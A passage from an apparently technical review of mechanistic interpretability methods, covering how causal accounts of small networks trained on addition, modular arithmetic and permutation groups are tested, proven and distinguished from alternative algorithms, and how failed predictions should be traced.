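| The values agree | $R_i(N_{\le i}(x)) = A_i(R_{i-1}(N_{\le i-1}(x)))$ | $R_i(N_{\le i}(x)) = A_{\le i}(x)$ |
| The answer survives replacement | $N(x) = N_{>i}(W_i(A_i(R_{i-1}(N_{\le i-1}(x)))))$ | $N(x) = N_{>i}(W_i(A_{\le i}(x)))$ |

Each must hold for at least a share $1 - \varepsilon$ of problems, at every stage. In the illustrative adder, the test in the left column would check whether the second layer combines the carry states that the first layer actually produced as the account predicts. The test in the right column would compute the carry from the digits and compare it with the carry in the network. If the first layer produces the wrong carry state for some digit columns, the account may pass the test on the left but fail the one on the right.

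To estimate $\varepsilon$, one counts the violations on test problems and reports the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. A perfect match on 80,000 problems therefore gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.00004 rather than 0.

Palumbo and colleagues applied this to a two-layer transformer that decides, with 99.76% accuracy, whether a logical formula with five variables and ten clauses can be true. On their account, the first layer reads the clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer each check whether certain combinations of true and false values make the formula true. If any of these neurons is active, the formula can be true. They described the neurons both with simple rules ("active if any of these combinations works") and with more detailed decision trees.

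| $\varepsilon$ for the neuron stage | Simple rules | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted and actual neuron states differ | 0.309 | 0.182 |
| Writing in the predicted states changes the answer | 0.0029 | 0.0128 |

The simple rules describe the neurons incorrectly more often but change the network's output less. If the researchers had looked only at the output, they would have preferred the worse description of the neurons.

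The translations can also help the replacement preserve the network's answers. The reading rule counts a neuron as active above 0.5, but the writing rule sets active neurons to 2. Without this boost, the replacement changed the answer on about 25% of formulas with the decision trees and 13% with the simple rules.

Palumbo and colleagues tested a well-known account by Nanda and colleagues of a network that adds modulo 113 using sines and cosines. They found a perfect match ($\varepsilon$ = 0.000335), but at the middle step they treated two states as equal whenever both had the same effects later in the network. When they compared the values at that step after rounding to one decimal place, $\varepsilon$ was 1. The account captures what matters for the answer but doesn't predict the network's actual values at the middle step.

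The paper also points out that when two parts of the network do the same work, errors in the account of them can go undetected unless the researcher replaces both at once. It sketches a condition that covers every combination of parts, but in its present form this condition would take too long to check.

### Proving a minimum accuracy

A test on sampled problems always leaves some problems unchecked. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the account to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of all problems right. For everything the account doesn't explain, they assume the values that would lower the network's accuracy most, so a better account leaves less to assume.

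Researchers trained 151 one-layer networks to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their account is that the attention head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. They could run all 16.8 million possible inputs, and the networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. A proof that used part of the account needed about 4 million times less computation than running every input, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3%. Proofs that relied on more of the account needed even less computation, but the best of these guaranteed only about 70%.

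The main obstacle is small irregularities in the weights that the account doesn't explain. In practice they largely cancel out, but the proof has to assume that they all add up towards a wrong answer. A low bound can therefore mean that the account is wrong or only that the proof overestimates their combined effect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi nevertheless see these proofs as a way to grade any causal account, because more accurate accounts give tighter bounds and simpler ones give shorter proofs.

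Such a proof would be attractive for a ten-digit adder, which has $10^{20}$ possible problems. However, a network guaranteed 95% accuracy over all of them could still fail every long cascade, so cascades would need a separate bound.

### Forty-six addition and subtraction networks

The revised version of Quirke and colleagues' study combines several of these approaches. They trained 46 networks on problems with 5 to 15 digits, tested each on a million problems, and counted a network as accurate if it got fewer than ten wrong. Of the 16 addition networks, 13 met this standard, as did 14 of the 23 "mixed" networks that both add and subtract, but only 2 of the 7 subtraction networks.

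They derived their account from patterns in the accurate networks and discarded earlier versions that failed their controls. It uses the carry state $t_i$ described earlier (0, 1, or U for a column that sums to 9). As a formula, the rule for combining a column with the one to its right is

$$T(x, y) = y \text{ if } x = \text{U}, \text{ otherwise } x$$

and the carry out of column 2, for example, is

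$$c_3 = T(T(t_2, t_1), t_0)$$

For 555 + 448 = 1003, the hundreds and tens columns each sum to 9 and the units column sums to 13. $T(\text{U}, \text{U})$ is U, and $T(\text{U}, 1)$ is 1, so the answer starts with a 1. The higher columns combine first, which suits a network that reads from left to right.

Subtraction works the same way, but with borrows. A column borrows if its upper digit is smaller than its lower digit and doesn't if it is larger. If the digits are equal, the borrow is uncertain. When the answer is negative, as in 325 − 329, the network must also work out the sign and then subtract the upper digits from the lower ones.

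A program then searched every network for a node that could compute each value in each column. The node had to attend to the right digits and come after the nodes whose results it needed, and its output had to separate the expected classes, such as 0, 1 and U. The program also ablated each candidate to check its effect. In all 27 accurate addition and mixed networks, it found every value that the account requires, in a permitted place and order. The head that computed a given value varied between networks, and some values were split between two heads.

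This is good evidence that the account isn't specific to one network. It is weaker evidence for the particular method the account describes, because the program could choose among many locations and most column-by-column methods need digit sums and carries. Running the same search for a deliberately false account would show how easily the search succeeds.

### Changing only the deciding carry

The patching experiments are more demanding. Quirke and colleagues ran them on four of the networks, two that add and two mixed ones, with six and eight digits. They chose donor problems that differ in whether a carry starts a cascade. In 3447 + 2555 = 6002, the tens digits and the hundreds digits each sum to 9, so the carry from the units passes through both and raises the thousands digit from 5 to 6. The donor 3441 + 2555 = 5996 has the same sums of 9 but no carry from the units. Transplanting its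 carry signal into the computation of the thousands digit should change that digit from 6 to 5 and leave the others alone. The control donor, 3448 + 2555, has a different units digit but still produces a carry, so transplanting its signal should change nothing.

In all four networks, the patches changed exactly the digit that the account predicts, while the controls did not. A network that used only the neighbouring column would not have responded to a change two or more columns away, so this result supports the claim that the carry depends on the whole cascade.

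The researchers also moved the carry input of the final MLP layer gradually from "no carry" to "carry". The layer's response was a step, switching from off to on at some point along the way. This happened in addition networks of five sizes and in the mixed ones. A step is consistent with a carry that is either 0 or 1, but also with a continuous estimate of the carry that the network rounds at the end, so it doesn't show that the network stores a two-valued carry before this layer.

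Two findings don't quite fit the account as written. The patches suggest that each column's own carry is a yes or no when the network computes it. The evidence for the third state, U, comes mainly from clusters in the heads' outputs. The clusters show that the network separates columns that sum to 9, but they don't show that later parts of the network use a third value.

The timing also differs from the account, in which the network has resolved all uncertainty by the "=". Probes found the resolved carry only where the network writes the answer, with a lag of two tokens in the smaller networks and three with eight digits. This counts against the account's timing but not its claim that the network uses a resolved carry.

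### A gap in the map of subtraction

Quirke and colleagues tested whether the nodes they had identified were enough by keeping those nodes and replacing the rest with their averages at each token position. The table shows the share of normal accuracy that remained.

| Network | Addition | Subtraction, positive answer | Subtraction, negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-digit addition | 0.94 | – | – |
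| 6-digit mixed | 0.89 | about 0.5 | about 0.37 |
| 8-digit mixed | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.66 |

In the five-digit network, the researchers kept 48 of 152 nodes. Random sets of 48 retained 0.00, which would be expected even if only ten nodes were indispensable, because a random set would contain all ten only about once in 200,000 draws.

A harsher version of the test replaced the outputs of the other 104 nodes with their outputs on random problems instead of averages, and accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.62. If these nodes were irrelevant, it wouldn't matter which problem their outputs came from. The account therefore covers most of what the network needs for addition, but the remaining nodes can still interfere with the answer.

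Subtraction did much worse, although the search had found every value that the account requires. In the six-digit network, the sign of the answer was always right, so the network still selected the correct operation. The errors were in particular digits, and the researchers traced them to attention heads in the last layer that deliver the borrow to those digits. The search had missed these heads because removing any one of them had almost no effect, as the others still supplied the borrow.

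Restoring about ten nodes raised the subtraction score to at least 0.94, while adding random nodes made little difference until there were about 80 of them. The researchers chose which nodes to restore after seeing which digits had failed, so the higher score alone isn't independent confirmation, but patching provided some. Replacing the whole group's outputs with those from a problem with the opposite borrow changed the digit every time, while using outputs from a problem with the same borrow never changed it. Patching one head at a time had almost no effect.

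The eight-digit network had a similar gap, but a single head delivered most of its borrow. Although both networks use a borrow in the same way, a description of the exact heads in the six-digit network would therefore be wrong for the eight-digit one.

The mixed networks also reuse their parts heavily. In one network that started from the weights of an addition network, 42 of the 48 inherited nodes still served addition, and 40 of the 48 served subtraction with a positive answer. The researchers could turn a subtraction digit into the correct addition digit in 96% of cases by replacing everything that the final layer uses to choose between the operations. Changing any single direction they tried did not achieve this, which is evidence against a simple switch between adding and subtracting.

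Quirke and colleagues ran the keep-only and restoration tests on only one training run for each kind of network, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between runs. For the largest networks, their maps are less detailed and their probes separate the carry poorly. They also haven't shown that any one head picks out the column that decides a cascade, or where the mixed networks resolve the borrow before the last-layer heads pass it on.

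## Could a different algorithm pass the same tests?

An explanation can pass demanding tests and still describe the wrong algorithm if a different algorithm would also have passed them. The best-documented cases come from small networks trained on modular addition and on combining permutations. Researchers have proposed and tested several explanations of how these networks work, then revised or replaced those explanations.

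### Addition as rotation

Modular addition wraps around, like hours on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that "grokked" this task, meaning they first memorised the training problems and only much later began to solve new ones.

The proposed explanation is that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $\omega a$, with $\omega = 2\pi k/113$. For $k = 1$, $\omega$ is about 3.19°, so 100 becomes 318.6° and 50 becomes 159.3°. Their sum is 477.9°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 117.9°, which is the angle for 37.

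*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps:

1. The network represents $a$ by $\cos(\omega a)$ and $\sin(\omega a)$, and $b$ in the same way.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

$$\sin(\omega(a+b)) = \sin(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) + \cos(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

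3. The output layer gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(\omega(a+b-c)) = \cos(\omega(a+b))\cos(\omega c) + \sin(\omega(a+b))\sin(\omega c)$$

The score is highest, at 1, when $c$ is the right answer, but with $k = 1$ alone the neighbouring wrong answers score 0.998. Other frequencies place different numbers next to the right answer, so the gap widens when the network adds the scores from several frequencies.

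Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and activations, and report that ablating frequencies confirmed the account. Ablating a frequency means removing the part of the activations that varies at that frequency. If the account is right, removing a frequency the network uses should make its answers worse, while removing any other should have little effect. But a network could pass this test with any algorithm that uses the same frequencies, whether or not it adds angles.

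### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a different algorithm that could pass the same tests. It calls this algorithm the "pizza" and the rotation algorithm the "clock". A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles.

A 12-hour dial shows why this works. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and twice 2 is 4. The midpoint between 10 and 6 lies in the direction of 8, and twice 8 is 16, which is 4 on the dial. All pairs that add to 4 have their midpoints on the line through 2 and 8, so later layers only need to identify which line the midpoint is on. The method fails for 11 and 5 because they lie opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the dial, which is on the line for every sum.

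McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, write the values after the attention layer as follows (here for any frequency):

$$h_{\text{clock}} = \big(\cos(\omega(a+b)),\ \sin(\omega(a+b))\big)$$

$$h_{\text{pizza}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\cos(\omega a) + \cos(\omega b),\ \sin(\omega a) + \sin(\omega b)\big)$$

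The midpoint is closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart on the circle. Its distance from the centre is $|\cos(\omega(a-b)/2)|$, and a pizza network's scores shrink by the same factor. The network therefore needs several frequencies, because numbers that are nearly opposite at one frequency can be close together at another.

Two measurements can use this difference to distinguish the algorithms. The first compares problems with the same sum but different distances between the numbers, such as 18 + 19 and 100 + 50, which both equal 37 modulo 113. The second compares the effect of a small change to the vector for $a$ with the effect of the same change to the vector for $b$. These effects must be identical in a pizza network, which uses only the sum of the two vectors, whereas in a clock network the effect of each number depends on the other.

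| Measurement | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the right answer for 18 + 19, at frequency 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score of the right answer for 100 + 50, at frequency 1 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Effect of the same small change to either number's vector | usually different | identical |

Ablating frequencies can't distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, since both use the same circles. Searching for the clock's characteristic output, $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, would also give a fairly good result on a pizza network. At any one frequency, this term alone accounts for $8/\pi^2$, or about 81%, of the variation in an ideal pizza network's scores. A researcher who expected a clock might attribute the remaining 19% to noise.

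The algorithm a network learns depends on its design and training. McCracken and colleagues get pizza networks by making the attention uniform, so that it can only average, and clock networks by letting the attention adapt to the input. They report that Zhong and colleagues also found both algorithms in the same network. Evidence for one algorithm at one frequency therefore doesn't rule out the other elsewhere in the network.

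### Matrices or cosets?

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a generalisation of the rotation account that covers any group, meaning a set of operations that can be combined and undone. One of their examples is $S_5$, the group of 120 ways to rearrange five cards. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

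Mathematicians can represent each rearrangement $x$ by a matrix $\rho(x)$, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. On the account of Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer $z$ the score

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(x)\,\rho(y)\,\rho(z^{-1})\big)$$

where $z^{-1}$ undoes $z$ and tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The score is highest when $z$ is the right answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is $2\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, which is the clock's score apart from the factor of 2.

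Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design on the same task but reached a different explanation, based on subgroups and cosets. A subgroup is a set of rearrangements in which combining any two, or undoing any one, gives a rearrangement that is also in the set. An example is the 24 rearrangements that leave the card in place 5 where it is. Combining each of these 24 with the same further rearrangement gives a coset, such as the 24 that move the card in place 5 to place 1.

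On the coset account, each neuron checks whether the answer belongs to a particular coset. The example below is adapted from theirs, for a neuron that checks whether the combined rearrangement moves the card in place 5 to place 1. The neuron receives one number from each rearrangement:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rearrangement moves the card in place 5 to place k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
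| Second rearrangement moves the card in place k to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers cancel exactly when $k$ is the same for both, meaning that the card moves from place 5 to place 1. If their sum is positive, the neuron fires and lowers the relative score of all answers that move the card this way. The neurons apply ReLU, a function that turns negative values into zero, so negative sums need a neuron with the opposite signs. Twenty-five such checks, one for each combination of starting place and destination, are enough to identify any rearrangement.

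Stander and colleagues had good evidence that the neurons have this structure. In 228 networks trained on rearrangements of five or six items, they divided how much each neuron's input varies within the cosets of a subgroup by how much it varies overall. For over 99.2% of neurons, this ratio was below 1 for some subgroup, and for most of these it was below one millionth. Removing all neurons with a ratio of 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-item networks. In the other two, it fell to 99% and 98%.

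They also looked for signs of matrix multiplication in the hidden layer and found none, except in a simple case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They argued that much of the earlier evidence fits cosets equally well. Chughtai and colleagues had found that the network's scores follow the trace of a matrix. But for one common choice of matrices for $S_5$, this trace is the number of cards that $z$ and the right answer send to the same place, minus 1. A network that runs the 25 checks and counts agreements would produce the same scores without multiplying any matrices.

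### The same interventions on a network without cosets

Stander and colleagues also tested the coset account by altering their networks, and the results matched its predictions. They swapped the tables that encode the first and second inputs, reversed the signs of the hidden neurons' inputs, replaced ReLU with the absolute value, and added random noise.

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then repeated the interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. The size of a subgroup must divide the size of the group, and 53 is prime, so the only subgroups are {0} and the whole group. Their cosets are either single numbers or the whole group, so these networks can't be using the coset algorithm.

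Each figure below is an average over 128 runs.

| Intervention | $S_5$: accuracy | $S_5$: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.00000197 | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Exchange the two input tables | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 0.00000197 | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Reverse the left sign only | 0% | 22.39 | 0.00% | 17.2 |
| Reverse the right sign only | 0% | 22.36 | 0.00% | 17.2 |
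| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Noise N(0, 0.1) | 99.99% | 0.00000296 | 99.51% | 0.0752 |
| Noise N(0, 1) | 97.8% | 0.0017 | 76.90% | 0.829 |
| Noise N(1, 1) | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Noise N(−1, 1) | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

(In the noise rows, the first number is the average of the noise and the second its spread. Wu and colleagues print the last setting as N(1, −1), evidently by mistake.)

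The effects differ in size, partly because Wu and colleagues trained for fewer steps and started from a higher loss. For example, N(0, 1) noise lowered accuracy to 76.90% in the modular adders but only to 97.8% in the card networks. As Wu and colleagues point out, though, the direction of each effect was the same in both. All of these results can be explained without cosets.

With cards, the order of the two rearrangements matters, so almost any explanation predicts that exchanging the tables will cause errors. Order doesn't matter in modular addition, yet the exchange is just as harmful there, because the network has learned a separate code for each input and now applies the wrong weights to both. The same mismatch probably occurred with the cards. If the exchange had only reversed the order, the network would still have been right on the 5.8% of pairs where order makes no difference, but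 it scored 1%.

**Reversing signs.** ReLU can be written as

$$\text{ReLU}(u) = \frac{u + |u|}{2}$$

In both kinds of network, the $u/2$ terms cancel when the output layer adds up the neurons, leaving only the $|u|/2$ terms. Reversing both signs turns $u$ into $-u$, which has the same absolute value, so the answers don't change.

Reversing one sign makes accuracy worse than random guessing. In the card example, the two numbers no longer cancel when $k$ is the same for both, unless $k$ is 3, so neurons often fire against the right answer. The modular adder works much like the pizza algorithm, and its scores contain the same factor $|\cos(\omega(a-b)/2)|$. With one sign reversed, it uses the difference between the two points instead of their sum. The difference is at 90° to the sum, and doubling the angle makes this 180°, so the right answer gets the lowest score instead of the highest. This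 would explain why accuracy was 0.00% when guessing would give 1.9%.

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value $|u|$ doubles the scores, since only $|u|/2$ matters. The answers stay the same, but the network gives them higher probabilities, so the loss falls. Doubling the scores should very roughly square a small loss, and 0.0711 squared is 0.0051, close to the measured 0.0045. Stander and colleagues presented this improvement as a strange property that the matrix account doesn't predict. The modulo-53 result shows that the improvement isn't specific to cosets either.

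Stander and colleagues expected that adding noise with an average of 1 would do more harm than adding noise with an average of −1, because the neurons in their network need inputs close to zero. Wu and colleagues don't explain why the modular adder shows the same pattern, but ReLU is probably responsible. When a neuron's input should be 0, ReLU cuts off most of the negative noise and lets most of the positive noise through. The remaining variance is about eleven times larger for the positive noise.

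Wu and colleagues concluded that failed interventions of this kind might be strong evidence against an account, but that successful ones are weaker evidence for it. The replication removes the interventions as a reason to prefer the coset account. It doesn't show that the card networks lack cosets, and it doesn't affect the measurements of how the neurons vary within cosets.

### An account that guarantees an accuracy

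Wu and colleagues proposed a more detailed account of the card networks. For $S_5$, the matrices of Chughtai and colleagues can move five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space onto one another, just as the corresponding rearrangements move the cards. Wu and colleagues call such a set of vectors a ρ-set. For four cards, the vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron.

Each neuron belongs to a pair of vectors $b$ and $b'$ from the set, and contributes this to the score of answer $z$:

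$$-\,b^\top \rho(z)\,b' \;\cdot\; \text{ReLU}\big[\,b^\top \rho(x)\,a - a^\top \rho(y)\,b'\,\big]$$

The vector $a$ is the same for all neurons in the circuit. The circuit has neurons for every pair, and since the matrices only move the vectors around within the set, one can relabel them in the sum. The total score is then

$$-\sum_{b,\,b'} b^\top \rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\,b' \;\cdot\; \text{ReLU}\big[\,a^\top(b - b')\,\big]$$

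For the right answer, the matrix for $x^{-1} z\, y^{-1}$ leaves $b'$ unchanged, so each term contains the product $b^\top b'$. If the vectors have length 1, this product is 1 for identical vectors and −1/4 for different ones. Identical pairs would lower the score, but ReLU gives zero for them, so all the active neurons raise the score of the right answer. For a wrong answer, the matrix moves some $b'$ onto a different $b$, and some of the active neurons lower its score.

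Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have the ρ-set form exactly when they both come from a single matrix representation and are constant on cosets. Chughtai and colleagues had correctly identified the first property, and Stander and colleagues the second, but neither property specifies how the neurons work together to produce the answer.

The new account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of $S_5$ much more often than another of the same dimension. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs 25 of the hidden layer's 128 neurons for the common one and 100 for the rare one.

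To test the account, Wu and colleagues used the proof method of Gross and colleagues described earlier:

1. Build an idealised copy of the network that follows the formula exactly. Its margin, the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one, is the same for every problem, so a single run is enough to find it.
2. For each problem, calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the copy's.
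3. Count the problems where the margin exceeds this limit. The real network must get all of these right.

They applied this to 100 networks trained on $S_5$, and built a similar proof from the coset account.

| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running all 14,400 problems | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-set account, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
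| ρ-set account, the 55 networks that appear to fit it | 91.7% | not reported separately |

The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 networks. This is stronger evidence than the interventions, because it covers every problem and wouldn't hold if the real weights differed greatly from the account. The 0% guarantee for cosets is less informative, because the proof uses the worst case wherever the coset account leaves something unspecified, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been too pessimistic.

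The other 45 networks don't fit the ρ-set account. In some, the vector $a$ varies between neurons, and in others, certain pairs of vectors are missing. Yet all 100 networks have the properties that the two earlier research teams described, so a researcher who checked only those properties would have attributed the same algorithm to all of them. The ρ-set account fits a smaller share of the networks trained on some other mathematical groups. It doesn't fit 78% of those trained on the even rearrangements of five cards.

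### One algorithm for every modular adder?

McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that such disagreements disappear at a higher level of description. They claim that all the transformers and multilayer perceptrons they trained on modular addition use the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The Chinese remainder theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder defines a coset, which is a set of evenly spaced numbers, and 10 is the only number below 91 in both cosets.

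This can't work exactly for a prime modulus, so the researchers introduced approximate cosets, sets of numbers that a neuron responds to similarly. For example, a neuron in a network that adds modulo 67 might have frequency 11. Moving from 0 to 6 then turns the angle by 6 × 11 = 66 steps out of 67, almost a full circle, so the neuron responds almost equally to 0, 6 and 61, and slightly less to 12 and 55. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a different such set, and the combined scores are highest for the number the sets share.

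They also prove how many frequencies are enough. Suppose that a network uses $m$ randomly chosen frequencies modulo $n$. With probability at least $\rho$ (here just a number), the right answer leads every other by more than a share $\delta$ of its own score if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For $n = 113$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the right side is about 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues say that Nanda and colleagues found three to eight, which agrees well with this result. In their own networks, the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, consistent with the theorem. When the modulus was 66, the networks tended to use frequencies that divide it and so produce exact cosets.

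The broadest evidence comes from replacing neurons with fitted sine waves. In multilayer perceptrons with one to four hidden layers, the researchers could do this in every layer and keep accuracy at 100%. In transformers, layers after the first also needed waves that depend on $a + b$.

This is good evidence that sine waves describe the neurons well. The claim about a shared *algorithm* is weaker because approximate cosets are defined so broadly. The researchers point out that any sine-shaped neuron satisfies their theorem about these cosets, so finding them in neurons already known to be sine waves is no further test. The number of frequencies does test the claim, and one type of network fails that test. Perceptrons with a single hidden layer and no trainable input table learn about $n/2$ frequencies, far more than the logarithm of $n$.

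They also suggest that coset-like structure will appear in networks trained on any group, though they trained networks only on modular addition. For permutations they rely on Stander and colleagues, and they don't cite the modulo-53 replication. The suggestion may still be right, since the ρ-set account also implies that neurons are constant on cosets.

### Different mechanisms or different descriptions?

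McCracken and colleagues relate their claim to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what problem a system solves, what procedure it follows, and how its parts carry out that procedure. Two accounts at different levels can both be true. The clock and the pizza both fit the abstract algorithm, just as two programs can search a list in the same order but store it differently.

At the level of the network's parts, though, the clock and the pizza are competing explanations, because they predict different scores for 100 + 50. Two accounts differ in substance if they predict different results for some measurement or intervention on the network. Otherwise, they describe the same mechanism. By this standard, counting the cards in matching places and taking the trace of the matrix are two descriptions of one score. Whether the hidden layer multiplies matrices is a substantive question,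 because it concerns what the neurons compute to produce the score. The neighbour rule and the full rule for carrying also differ in substance, because they give different answers to 445 + 555.

One mechanism can look like two when researchers measure it in unsuitable coordinates. Earlier analyses of networks that *multiply* modulo a prime found that they used all frequencies at once, which suggested a completely different algorithm from the one used for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the use of a Fourier transform designed for addition. Under the transform for multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and they show that the network reduces multiplication to addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁷, which is 3 modulo 7. The network can therefore add the exponents 3 and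 4 as angles on a circle with six steps. A researcher who tested for "few frequencies" with the wrong transform would have rejected a correct explanation.

Recent formal work makes it harder to argue that a good fit singles out one explanation. In the extreme case, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm. Researchers often explain a language model through a simpler replacement network whose features they can label. In a narrower result, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves upper limits on how much the replacement's output can differ from the original's over a whole range of inputs. For one layer of GPT-2, retraining the replacement lowered this limit by about 90% and left 81% fewer features active.

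Both versions replace the same activations but use very different numbers of features to explain them. The lower limit is a reason to prefer the retrained version, but a third set of features might achieve the same limit. The guarantees of Wu and colleagues have the same weakness in principle, because they show that a network stays close to the proposed algorithm but don't rule out a different description that fits equally well.

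### Testing the tests

The modulo-53 replication suggests a procedure for choosing tests before relying on them:

1. List the proposed tests, and write down the result that the account predicts for each.
2. Find a control network that can't be using the proposed algorithm. The task may rule the algorithm out, as with 53, or the design may. With uniform attention, for example, the attention layer can't multiply its inputs as the clock requires. One can also set the weights by hand to carry out a known alternative.
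3. Match the control to the original network as closely as possible in size, training and accuracy. Scale any added noise to the typical size of each network's activations.
4. Run every test on both networks, using several training runs of each.
5. Drop the tests that the control passes as evidence for the account.
6. Run the remaining tests on a network known to use the algorithm, such as one compiled from code. If it fails them, the tests are faulty.

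Step 5 would rule out all of the interventions in the table above. A more specific test would replace the number that each neuron receives from one rearrangement with the number from another rearrangement in the same coset, for all neurons at once. The coset account predicts that the answers will stay correct. A control could divide the numbers from 0 to 52 into five arbitrary groups and make the same kind of replacement within each group, which should produce wrong answers. This test would not distinguish the coset account from the ρ-set account, which makes the same prediction.

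The one-layer network of Quirke and Barez could serve as a control for an account of an adder that resolves long cascades, because it fails on problems like 445 + 555. A carry probe tested on random problems might do well on this network, and removing the network's carry heads lowers its accuracy, so neither test would be good evidence that an adder resolves long cascades. Transplanting the units carry from 3441 + 2555 into 3447 + 2555 should distinguish such an adder from the control. The control's thousands digit should stay the same, because the network doesn't use the units column for that digit.

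## Which results count against an account, and how strongly?

Suppose a researcher copies the hundreds carry from a run of 147 + 251 into a run of 147 + 255, expecting 302, but the network still answers 402. The failed prediction relied on the account's algorithm and on assumptions about where and in what form the network holds the carry, whether another part supplies a copy, and whether the patch works. Philosophers of science call these auxiliary assumptions. The algorithm or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but the result alone doesn't show which.

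### Tracing a failed prediction

It makes sense to start with the assumptions that are cheapest to check:

1. Check the procedure. The network should answer both problems correctly, and a patch after the last layer should transfer the donor's answer.
2. Patch the whole vector at the named position, not just one head or direction. The hundreds digits are the same in both problems, so if the answer now starts with 3, the place may be right and the assumed form wrong.
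3. Repeat the patch at other layers and positions, in case the account has the wrong place.
4. Patch all the suspected places together, in case one of them backs up another.

Only if all of these fail is there much reason to doubt that the network uses a carry at all.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) describes a failure that came from the method. The paper studies a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters that reads sequences of brackets and tracks how many are open. McCann planned to use a shortcut called attribution patching to predict how much the loss would change when one component was set to its average value. The shortcut multiplies the current slope of the loss by the change in the component's value. Across five training runs, the correlation between predicted and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 and was negative in three.

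The shortcut caused the problem. Near the end of training, the slope is close to zero and mostly noise, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a large change. McCann replaced it with integrated gradients, which add up the slopes along the whole path from the average value to the actual one, and the correlations rose above 0.9995. But this sum is mathematically guaranteed to equal the measured effect, apart from rounding. As McCann acknowledges, the new test can't fail, so passing it is no evidence for the account. A repaired method should still be able to produce results that contradict the account.

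### Results and verdicts

The table assumes the researcher has already checked the procedure. "Placement" covers where the network holds a value, what form the value takes, and which parts supply it.

| Result | What it counts against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The network gets long cascades and their matching problems without a carry right | Accounts with limited look-ahead | Rejects the algorithm |
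| The network consistently gives the neighbour rule's wrong answers, such as 0900 for 445 + 555 | The full rule, for this network | Rejects the algorithm |
| A probe reads the carry, but transplanting it changes nothing | The claim that this location controls the answer | Rejects only the placement |
| Patching one part changes nothing, but patching its group changes the digit as predicted | The claim that this part does the job alone | Rejects only the placement |
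| Patching only the head that should bring the carry moves the whole column result | A separate carry at that site | Rejects only the placement |
| The predicted change appears at another layer or position | The named location | Rejects only the placement |
| Donors with the same carry change the answer as often as donors with the opposite carry | The claim that the activation holds only the carry | Rejects only the placement |
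| A linear probe finds no carry | At most a linear code at that point | Settles nothing about the algorithm |
| Ablation lowers accuracy, and the errors are arbitrary | Nothing specific | Settles nothing |
| The patched answers match none of the predicted ones | Nothing specific | Settles nothing |
| The account passes, but so does a control network that can't use the algorithm | The test itself, as in the modulo-53 replication | Settles nothing |

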